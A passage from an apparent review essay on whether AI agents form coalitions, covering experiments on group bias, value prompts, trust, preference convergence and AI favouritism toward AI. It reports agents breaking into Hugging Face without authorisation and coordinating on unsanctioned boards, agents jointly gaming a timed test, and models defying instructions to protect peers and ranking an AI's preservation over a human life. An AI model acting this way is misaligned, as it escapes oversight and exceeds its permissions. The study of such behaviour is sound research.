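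Even a full understanding of individual agents wouldn't settle how a population behaves. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 simple learning agents with arbitrary A and B labels. Each agent trusts others more when they agree with it. It moves toward the opinions of agents it trusts and away from those of agents it distrusts. Some agents are biased and treat messages from their own group as more agreeable than they are, and messages from the other group as less agreeable than they are.

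When the bias was weak or rare, the population still split into two hostile camps, but these were unrelated to the labels. When it was stronger and more common, the camps matched the labels. At very high levels of bias, agents trusted their own group whatever its members believed. Hiding the labels, which Del Giudice and colleagues recommend, might therefore prevent a split along label lines, but the population could still divide in other ways. In separate tests, a real language model changed its opinions in the direction predicted by the simulation's rules in 95% of cases, and its trust in 86%.

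### Whether models are replaying famous experiments

The training data of language models probably includes many descriptions of minimal-group experiments and their results. A model that recognises the set-up could produce the expected result without having any general tendency to take sides. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg made a broader version of this criticism in 2025, in response to a study in which populations of models developed shared conventions. They argued that behaviour that seems to emerge among language models can't be distinguished from behaviour that leaked from the training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that such contamination is an important problem but maintains that it doesn't explain the study's main results.

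Naming an experiment in the prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave models a well-known conformity test, in which several people misjudge the length of a line before the participant answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the others when the prompt presented the test as a routine task. When the prompt named the experiment, it followed them 83.3% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either case.

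When the prompt for a minimal-group task named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B gave its own group an advantage equal to 22% to 25% of the points if the groups came from the textbook version. With invented groups, the advantage was 13% to 15%. When it was given no personality to play, the model refused to take part in 10% to 24% of trials, depending on the version, and Bose considers those refusals the more important finding. The comparison between textbook and invented groups covers only completed trials, so it is a rough guide to how much of the favouritism came from the model's memory of the experiment.

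Chen answers the criticism with the invented histories. An agent reciting the textbook result would favour its own group, and wouldn't switch to the other side because its own group had done so. This is a good argument that the agents aren't reciting that one experiment, but their training data also contain many examples of people copying those around them, so they may still be imitating a general human habit. Agents that learned to take sides from people will still take sides, so for predicting coalitions, the possibility of imitation matters mainly when AI systems face situations with no human precedent.

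The voting games are harder to explain as recitation, because their prompts mention no groups, rivalry or experiment. Agents have also formed a group outside studies of group behaviour. Caticha and colleagues recount that in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents' cybersecurity skills, some of the agents coordinated an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Del Giudice and colleagues, roughly 700 of some 1,200 separately launched agents had organised themselves on a shared message board. Some called themselves a collective. The agents had started with separate tasks and then took up one another's goals, so here working together seems to have made their goals similar, rather than similar goals leading them to work together.

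## Language-model agents given different values

A few studies change what the agents favour, whereas the label experiments changed only what agents saw beside one another's names. These studies are the closest so far to a direct test of whether similar goals lead agents to join together.

### Giving an agent values, and checking that it has them

A developer can give a model values by training it, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until it favours some outcomes over others. The experimenters here instead wrote the values into each agent's prompt, which is cheaper. A typical prompt begins, "You are a person attributing extremely more importance to power". A prompted value lasts only while the prompt is present, and it competes with whatever the model learned in training.

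Most of the prompts draw on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are compatible, while opposite ones, such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), conflict. Distance on the circle can therefore serve as a measure of how much two agents' goals differ, but only a rough one, because the values are broad and don't specify who should benefit. Two agents that both value power are at the same point on the circle, but each may want the power for itself, as Charles and Francis each wanted Milan.

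Researchers usually use a questionnaire to check whether an agent has taken on the values it was given. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o rate how well it matched descriptions of various people, on a scale from 1 to 6. It scored 3.2 for power with no value prompt, 6.0 when the prompt told it to value power, and 1.1 when the prompt told it to reject power. The corresponding scores for benevolence were 5.5, 5.9 and 1.2, so telling GPT-4o to be benevolent barely changed its score.

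A model can pass this check just by repeating its prompt. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) used a harder one in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*. They took 1,238 profiles from a survey of real people's values and had agents with those profiles debate topics such as the retirement age. Another model then judged from each agent's first two conversations whether the agent clearly leaned the way its profile indicated. In a smaller test with 82 agents, they removed details such as age, religion and country, leaving only the values.

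| Model | Showed its values, full profile | Showed its values, values only | Drifted later, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 71.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 68.3% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 39.0% | 6.4% |

Most agents with a full profile never showed their assigned values, though few changed much afterwards. A persuasive speaking style multiplied the odds of failing to show them by three to five. Moderates, the agents in the middle on both of the survey's scales, made up 19.8% of the assigned profiles but only 6.6% to 13.0% of the final ones. A language model judged the agents' values, so these figures are approximate. Still, a population designed to be evenly spread may be lopsided, and any claim about goal distance should rest on how the agents behave.

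Agents' values can also change during an experiment. In *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), simulated agents with cooperative or competitive drives shifted their values toward those of an agent they saw as successful, and the population converged quickly. Atif and colleagues' agents may have drifted so little because they only talked. Allies who have similar values at the end of a game may have become similar after joining forces, so the experimenter needs to measure their values before they choose each other.

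### Trust after a conversation

Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025), in *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, tested whether agents with closer values like each other more. They compared three models from 2024 and picked Gemini 1.5 Flash, which took on assigned values best. They then used all 55 possible pairs of Schwartz's ten values, including each value paired with itself, and added 10 pairs based on the four broad groups of values.

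Each pair held ten conversations about hobbies and ten about what to prioritise in a house they would share, in both English and Japanese. That comes to 2,600 conversations. Afterwards, each agent rated its trust in the other from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages for the 55 pairs:

| Relation between the two values | English, house | English, hobbies | Japanese, house | Japanese, hobbies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
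| Identical | 4.52 | 3.70 | 4.15 | 3.87 |
| Same broad group | 3.97 | 3.15 | 3.97 | 3.74 |
| Neither close nor opposed | 2.90 | 2.27 | 3.62 | 3.23 |
| Opposed | 2.06 | 1.70 | 3.43 | 3.39 |

In English, the effect is large. The gap between identical and opposed values in the house conversations is about 2.5 points, or 1.6 times the standard deviation of all ratings in that setting. Agents also used a seven-point scale to rate how close they felt, and in the English conversations about hobbies, closeness fell from 5.9 for identical values to 2.3 for opposed ones.

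In Japanese, the gap was only 0.5 to 0.7 points for trust and a third of a point or less for closeness. One reason may be that the model took on its assigned values less fully in Japanese, so the agents differed less. Sakamoto and colleagues also suggest that the model learned a cultural emphasis on harmony from Japanese text. If that's right, the ratings partly reflect how people write about relationships in each language, which makes them a weak basis for predicting whom an AI system would side with when it had something to lose.

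Trust ratings also tended to be higher overall among agents that valued things such as benevolence, universalism or tradition. Agents that valued personal gain struggled to build trust, especially with agents unlike themselves.

These ratings are weak evidence that the agents would form alliances, because the agents gave up nothing, excluded no one and never had to choose between two partners.

### Communities that write their own rules

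*On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (2025) describes experiments with communities of 4, 10 and 30 agents, run on Llama 3.1 70B, in which agents could choose whom to talk to. To give an agent its values, Huang, Zhao and colleagues had a model write a story about an ethical dilemma, then asked the agent to reflect on what the story showed it cared about. Some agents got one value and others got two neighbouring ones. In some communities all the agents had similar values, and in others they had no assigned values.

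The agents spent 25 rounds at a sort of online party, where they could invite one another to chat and accept or decline invitations. Agents without assigned values formed loose clusters that looked random. Those with one value each formed tight groups with few links between them, which Huang and colleagues describe as organised around shared values. Those with two values also formed groups, but with more links between them.

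The bridges make sense. Ten agents that each hold a different value from Schwartz's circle have no values in common. If each agent also holds the next value along the circle, it shares one value with each of its two neighbors, which links all ten in a ring. Cross-cutting disagreements had a similar effect in the models of friendship and hostility.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing agents with similar values seeking each other out, but the evidence is a description of network diagrams. Huang and colleagues don't report how much more often similar agents talked or compare the groups with what chance would produce. One of the clusters they name would be odd if the clusters formed around shared values, because it combines hedonism with conservation, the broad group of values that includes conformity. Sakamoto and colleagues treat hedonism and conformity as opposed, and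 in one of their settings an agent that valued hedonism gave one that valued conformity the lowest possible trust rating.

After the party, each agent proposed two rules for the community's constitution. Huang and colleagues sorted the rules by the political philosopher they most resembled. Nearly 90% of the rules from agents without assigned values were in the spirit of Rousseau, stressing consensus and inclusion. For agents with assigned values, the share was still 80.3%, and another 15.7% of their rules were in the spirit of Locke, stressing individual rights and fair procedure. Agents that valued power or security leaned more toward Hobbesian rules, which stress hierarchy and order.

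The diverse communities split up socially but mostly proposed compatible rules. Communities whose agents each had two values proposed 20% to 30% more high-quality rules than those whose agents had one, and settled more steadily on shared norms. According to the abstract, extreme diversity causes instability, but the paper includes no figures for this, and its most diverse communities had the highest overall scores. The agents could comment on each other's proposals but didn't vote on them, so the study can't show whether a majority would have imposed its rules on the rest.

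### A town where agents can give or attack

Zhang and colleagues simulated 25 GPT-4o agents in a town with three factories. Each agent starts with 7 to 9 units of resources, uses about one a day, and dies if it runs out. Every day, it can work, explore or create a new resident. It can also give resources away, propose merging two factories, or attack another agent. A successful attack kills the victim and gives the attacker everything the victim owned, while a failed one has no effect. An attacker with two more units than its victim succeeds 88% of the time.

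The town's agents must cooperate to survive. A group of 25 agents needs 25 units a day. Under the study's production formula, they would make about 17 if they were spread evenly over three equal factories, and almost 25 if they merged all three into one.

In the main runs, every agent had the same value prompt. The researchers used GPT-5 to count acts of cooperation and betrayal in the logs. When the prompt emphasised power, betrayals rose from about 10% to 30% of these acts. One agent invited another to join an attack on a third, then attacked the one it had invited. A prompt to reject benevolence made the population collapse quickly. This was partly just obedience, since the prompt included instructions to pursue one's own advantage and disregard others' wellbeing.

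Tradition is the value most relevant to whether agents form blocs. When agents were prompted to emphasise it, the share of cooperative acts rose from about 90% to nearly 100%, and resources were spread more equally. But the agents stuck to their established partners and were slow to accept newcomers, so the town grew less. When agents were prompted to reject tradition, they formed new partnerships more readily and the population briefly boomed. The evidence on newcomers comes from selected logs, so it shows that this happened but not how often.

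A town of traditionalists therefore behaved somewhat like an exclusive bloc, generous to its members and wary of outsiders. But every resident had the same value prompt, so differences in values can't explain the wariness. The content of the agents' values mattered more than the distance between them. A forecast based only on goal distance would miss this, because one town can be far more open than another that is equally uniform.

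The researchers also ran mixed towns, where each agent had a 50% chance of getting a prompt to reject a certain value and otherwise got no value prompt. They estimated how many residents a town could lose from its stable population before it slid toward collapse:

| Value that about half the agents reject | Residents the town can lose |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 |
| Power | 11.2 |
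| Tradition | 21.4 |

Mixing values made the town more fragile in two cases and slightly less fragile in the third, so diversity alone did not predict division or stability in this study. Zhang and colleagues measured how each town fared as a whole but did not test whether agents with the same prompt sided with one another, so the results don't establish whether shared values lead agents to group together.

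### Groups that nobody assigned

Agents have also formed groups outside experiments. On Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, AI agents post and comment in thousands of topic communities, and people are supposed only to watch. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) mapped who replied to whom among 17,417 accounts. The network split into communities more sharply than random networks in which each account had the same number of links as in the real one, and its communities were more equal in size. This looks a little like a world of many blocs with no dominant one.

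The communities don't seem to reflect what agents say they care about, though. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, analysed 1.3 million posts from 40 days and found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile. In 92.5% of communities, every topic appeared in roughly equal proportions. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms, and a coalition can't do much if its members hardly ever answer one another.

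*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna et al., 2026) describes one possible exception. It examined which of the 100 best-connected agents posted in the same communities during the site's first 12 days. Fourteen of them formed a tight cluster devoted to promoting a single cryptocurrency, Nano. But they had names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot, and one person could easily have set them all up, in which case the agents didn't find each other. There is also no sign that they kept others out.

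How much people steered the rest is also unclear. A security flaw in the early weeks suggested that the site did little to check whether an account belonged to an agent or a person. For this reason, Price and colleagues avoid claims about the agents' intentions, and Hou and Ji call Moltbook a hybrid of humans and AI. Even genuine agents typically fetched instructions from the site every half hour and followed them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that behaviour shifted abruptly when the site changed those instructions.

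In June 2026, thousands of agents discovered that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their test environments, and they used it to help one another pass a timed test, although nobody had asked them to. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. According to *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026), simple models in which agents copy whatever they can see reproduce how many agents gathered on each page and how they named themselves. The same models explain why each page was consistent but different from the others. An observer might mistake the groups on different pages for factions with different goals, when each group had copied what was already on its page.

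The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were a more capable group. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, and a summary by Redwood Research adds that the agents developed their own technologies for communicating and coordinating.

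This is strong evidence that separately launched agents can organise themselves, but much weaker evidence that they sort by goal. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, so the group was probably not very diverse. An investigator could look for sorting by comparing the original tasks of the roughly 700 agents that joined with those of the 500 or so that didn't. Knowing how the first members found one another would also help, but nearly all the data came from one week in July, and agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May.

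### Looking for coalitions inside the models

Agents may be working together before their behaviour shows it. In May 2026, researchers introduced a method for looking for coalitions in the agents' *hidden states*, the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. For each pair of agents, the method estimates the *mutual information* between their hidden states, which is how much knowing one agent's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. It then divides the agents into groups, splitting them where the mutual information is lowest.

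Suppose there are four agents, A, B, C and D. The links between A and B and between C and D each have a strength of 0.9, and the other four links each have a strength of 0.1. Separating A and B from C and D cuts links with a total strength of 0.4. The total is 1.1 for separating A from the rest, and 2.0 for separating A and C from B and D. The first division has the lowest total, so it is the most likely boundary between coalitions. With many agents, there are too many divisions to check one by one, so the method uses *spectral partitioning*, a standard technique that finds a good division from the table of link strengths.

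The method recovered coalitions that the researchers had built into groups of reinforcement-learning agents, and it did not report coalitions when agents behaved alike without sharing information. In a separate test, a language model read descriptions of teams. The method found those teams in the model's hidden states and tracked the changes when members switched sides. When a team label conflicted with how the agents interacted, the label influenced the hidden states more, which fits the label experiments.

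In the language-model test, however, the prompt described the teams, which made them easier to detect than a coalition formed in secret. The method also needs access to hidden states, which companies rarely give outsiders, so it would be hard to use where several companies' agents meet. Two agents might have strongly linked states just because they are reading the same document. Linked states also don't show whether the agents' goals are similar, so an investigator would have to measure the goals separately and check whether they match the division.

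### The missing experiment

No experiment has yet varied the distance between agents' goals and let them choose allies when the choice makes a difference to their payoffs. It wouldn't be especially hard to run. Suppose each agent needs a partner to fund a project, and each pair funds whichever project has the highest total value for its two members. An agent without a partner gets nothing. The values to three of the agents might be:

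| Project | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Q | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A and B have almost the same goals, with a correlation of 0.98, while A and C have nearly opposite ones, at −0.97. If A chooses B, they fund P and A gets 10 points. If A chooses C, they fund Q and A gets 6, which is 4 points fewer because C's goals differ so much from A's.

The experimenter then has C offer A a payment and varies its size. An agent that cares only about its goals should choose C once the payment is above 4. If agents typically choose C only when the payment reaches 7, they prefer similar partners for some reason beyond the outcome. If they switch at 4, similarity matters only through the projects it leads to, and a large enough payment will overcome it. The alliance games can't distinguish these two cases, because their players mostly compete for the same prize.

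A program would enforce the payment in half of the runs, and C could break its promise in the other half. An agent that expects C to pay only half the time should demand more than 8. If agents ask for about 4 with enforcement and much more without it, distrust is the main obstacle to a coalition, and binding agreements should help them form one.

Researchers would have to hide labels by giving every agent a new random name each round and having it make offers through a form, so that its writing style didn't reveal its model. In some runs, all the agents would use one model. In others, the models would be mixed, with goals assigned at random across them. Each agent would learn about the others' goals from a list of their past choices. The researchers would measure each agent's goals from its choices before it met the others, and use the distances between the measured goals in the analysis.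 They should also repeat the test with goals that came from training, since a prompted goal may be too shallow to affect whom an agent trusts.

In a second stage, groups of four would share a budget and vote on whether to admit a fifth agent. Some applicants would raise every member's payoff but have distant goals, while others would have close goals but lower everyone's payoff. A group that rejected the first kind and admitted the second would be putting similarity ahead of its own interests. Halfway through, the experimenter would double one group's budget without warning. If agents with distant goals still had their share of the projects several rounds later, that would be evidence of broad pluralism. If the richer group dropped them, the earlier cooperation probably depended on the groups being equally matched.

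## Whether AI systems are closer to one another than to people

Experimenters can assign goals to an agent, but the systems people use also have preferences from training. If those preferences were similar across models and very different from people's, agents that grouped themselves by goal similarity would form separate groups of AI systems and people. This could happen even if no system cared whether its partners were machines.

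### How researchers measure a model's preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model's answers can vary.

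They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In the fit, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which represents how much the model wavers about it. The chance that a model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the chance is Φ(0.8), or 79%. The fitting program searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce the model's actual choices.

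This gives each model a list of 500 utilities. To compare two models, Mazeika and colleagues calculated the *cosine similarity* of their lists, which is the correlation from the Milan example without subtracting each list's average. More capable models had more similar lists, even across model families. They were also more consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the lists converge because developers train large models on much of the same text.

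Sharing a developer seems to make models only slightly more similar. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models generalise deep values or surface preferences, two models from the same developer agreed on 76.8% of questions, compared with 72.2% for models from different developers.

### Where people fall on the same scale

The convergence result compares models only with one another. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave models and people the same kind of dilemma. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible responses, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten values. Five American models, five Chinese models and 47 Americans then chose among four responses at a time. Each participant got a profile of ten numbers, the share of choices that went to each value.

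Every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00. Pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The design exaggerates this contrast somewhat. Most of the models answered 75,000 questions, while each person answered about 110, so each number in a person's profile has a sampling error of roughly three percentage points, which tends to weaken the correlations between people. Two models can also have similar profiles but make different choices. If each picks benevolence 20% of the time, they match on that value even if they pick it in different dilemmas.

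The average model and the average person had a correlation of 0.99, so on this measure models are about as close to the average person as to one another. But a coalition would involve actual people, who can differ from the average. Suppose half the people in a building want 18 degrees, the other half want 24, and every AI system wants 21. The systems agree perfectly with one another and with the human average, but each is 3 degrees from every person. The two human camps are 6 degrees apart, so the systems are closer to each camp than the camps are to each other, which would make them natural partners for either.

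In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between models and people. They compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, using a distance that reflects both a group's average values and how much those values vary. Most models were further from their nearest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other (0.484).

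Both results can be true because correlation doesn't measure how strongly someone holds a value. Huang and colleagues noticed that their models ranked the values much as people did but gave them higher or lower scores.

Zhang and colleagues describe the models as more uniform than any human population, partly because 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the people of any country. This is weak evidence that the models are similar to one another, because a model's variation comes from questioning one system many times, while a country's comes from questioning different people.

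The reasons models give are better evidence that models draw on a narrow set of values. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), the ten values that models mentioned most often when explaining moral judgments made up 81.6% of all their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten.

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam et al., 2025) compared people with six models, all now old, on 30 everyday tasks that involved values. All six models differed significantly from people on 21 of the tasks. But at least some models differed from one another on 27 tasks, and every model differed from every other on seven. Models can therefore differ from people without being similar enough to one another to form a bloc.

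### How stable the answers are

Many of these preferences may exist only because the model had to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended, and the share of stated-preference questions they answered this way ranged from 48% to 100% across models. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a model that had to choose between saving lives in different countries produced a ranking of countries, but its answers looked very different on a scale with a neutral midpoint. If two indifferent models lean the same way when forced to choose, their fitted utilities will match, even though neither would give up anything for the outcome it picked.

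A model's preferences also shift with the task it is doing, and the task matters more than the exact wording of the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models chose between outcomes with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model traded one for the other varied by a factor of 2.47 across contexts.

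Some of the changes affected choices between AIs and people. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

The measurements are good enough to show that models generally prefer saving lives to receiving money, but they can't reliably show whether a model's goals are slightly closer to another model's or to its user's. A model's choice of allies could depend on a difference that small.

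In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose, so the choice had a consequence for the model. More capable models had more consistent preferences, which replicates part of the 2025 result, but they didn't test whether preferences converge as models improve. For a typical pair of models, the rank correlation was about 0.79 across ten types of question but only 0.5 to 0.6 across nine sectors of work. Several pairs had correlations near zero or slightly below it.

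The models also had free time to do whatever they liked. They wrote very similar essays, and a labelling model classed 84% of them as contemplative. When the models had software tools, their activities differed more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Someone who saw only their writing could easily overestimate how much their goals have in common.

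### Similar answers without shared goals

If a model's answers reveal a goal, the model should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models. They first fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked each model for a piece of writing, such as an essay or a translation, and told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

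Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece of work was for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. The models could do better, since judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of the competition. Models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, with judges preferring it to work with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. So at least some values from training affect the quality of models' work, but a high rank in a list of choices is poor evidence that a model will pursue the outcome.

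Two models can also give matching answers and still be rivals, as Charles and Francis were. If there is only one parrot, two models that both rank "You receive a pet parrot" highly are competing for it. The models in the task study tended to avoid property and retail work, and two agents that both dislike a job will each try to leave it to the other. Matching answers can show that two models share a goal only if the outcome means the same thing whichever model is answering.

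### Copies of one model

Copies of one model share all their trained preferences, whereas two similar models may still differ on the outcome in dispute. If the copies also have the same instructions, and those instructions describe a state of the world to bring about, they can form a bloc without negotiating. They have no differences to settle, and each can predict the others by working out what it would do in their place. A copy also has little reason to fear losing power to another copy that would use it the same way.

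Such a bloc can be powerful even if its members never communicate. Suppose 1,000 agents vote on a series of proposals. One model accounts for 400 of them, and 60 other models account for ten each. All copies of a model vote alike. The 400 need only 11 of the 60 smaller groups for a majority, while their opponents need 51. If each smaller group is equally likely to take either side, the 400 will win almost every vote without any secret agreement for an investigator to find.

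Identical decisions are less useful when copies need to divide up work, because they may all start on the same job. Giving each copy a number and a rule for using it would solve this.

The situation changes when copies have different *principals*, the people or organisations they act for. Suppose a copy's utility gives a weight of w to its principal's task and 1 − w to its trained preferences. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the two parts are unrelated and vary equally across outcomes. The correlation between two copies is then

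((1 − w)² + r × w²) / ((1 − w)² + w²)

where r is the correlation between their tasks.

| Weight on the task | Correlation if the tasks are unrelated (r = 0) | Correlation if the tasks are opposed (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.06 | −0.88 |

Copies with opposed tasks, such as haggling for a buyer and for a seller, become rivals once the task has more than half the weight in each copy's goals. If the tasks are unrelated, the copies' goals only become less similar, unless both tasks need the same scarce resource, which makes r negative.

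In ordinary work, how AI systems behave probably depends mostly on the task. The three Claude agents that fought over one piece of software had identical training, and the models in Zhou and Ackerman's study responded far more to an appeal for effort than to outcomes they had said they preferred. A thousand copies of a model would therefore act as a bloc if one company ran them all for the same purpose, but more like a market if a thousand customers each used one for their own purposes.

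The hired copies could still act as a bloc on a particular task if it strongly conflicts with their trained preferences. For example, a thousand agents working for rival customers might all refuse the same harmful order.

### Whether models favour AI over people

AI systems could also side with one another because they favour AI as such, whatever their goals. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, looked for this in how models choose between texts. They gathered human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had models write new ones. A model then saw both descriptions of the same item, in both orders, and chose which to recommend. Thirteen research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written what. When GPT-4 had written the AI text, the results were:

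| Item | Models chose the AI description | People chose the AI description |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

People also preferred GPT-4's descriptions of papers and films, so quality may explain part of the models' preference, but it can hardly explain the gap of 53 percentage points for products. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the text, the gap disappeared for films and shrank for the other items. The human sample was tiny, and all the models are now old.

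Preferring AI-written text is different from being loyal to AI. The preference benefits a person who uses a model to write an advertisement as much as it would an AI seller, and it puts a person who writes without a model at a disadvantage.

The models didn't clearly favour their own writing over other models' writing. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), the same five models wrote and judged the texts, so a liking for one's own text could be separated from a liking for AI text in general. For products, models chose AI text over human text 78.8% of the time when it was their own and 77.5% when another model had written it. Across all three kinds of item, after adjusting for how appealing each writer's text was and how much each judge liked AI text, the advantage of a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The study would probably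 have detected an advantage of 3.4 points or more. This bias would therefore favour AI text from any developer over human text, without dividing the models into rival camps.

Dividing points between recipients is a more direct test of favouritism. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini chose from 13 ways to split points between two others. In one version, option 7 gave both recipients 12 points, and each step toward option 1 moved a point from the second recipient to the first. When the first was from the agent's own group and the second was an agent from another group, the average choice was 4.17, or roughly 15 points for the insider and 9 for the outsider. When both recipients were from the same group, the average was close to 7.

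When the researchers then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the average choice moved to 6.72 and the favouritism disappeared in all three versions of the task. These agents treated people better than they treated unfamiliar AI agents, which is the opposite of an alliance against humans.

However, when the agents had reason to doubt that the others were really human, they favoured their own group again, with average choices between 2.9 and 6.4 in the same version of the task. This could matter online, where an agent often can't check whether it is dealing with a person. The evidence comes from one small model, and each agent was playing a school pupil, so it may not have thought of its own group as AI. In the other label experiments, some newer models ignored arbitrary groups unless they had seen others favour their own group.

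However, Mazeika and colleagues estimated from forced choices that GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some people, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They derived these estimates from the rates at which the model traded one outcome for another, which are among the results that vary most with context.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes went against their instructions in order to protect another model, although nobody had asked them to. They did this even when the other model had been uncooperative, and more often when it had cooperated. The abstract links the behaviour to past interaction and doesn't mention similarity. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that the researchers suggested the cause might be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to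 other agents", or perhaps something like solidarity among AI systems. Reluctance to do harm should make models at least as protective of a person in a comparable position, whereas solidarity would make them more protective of AI than of people.
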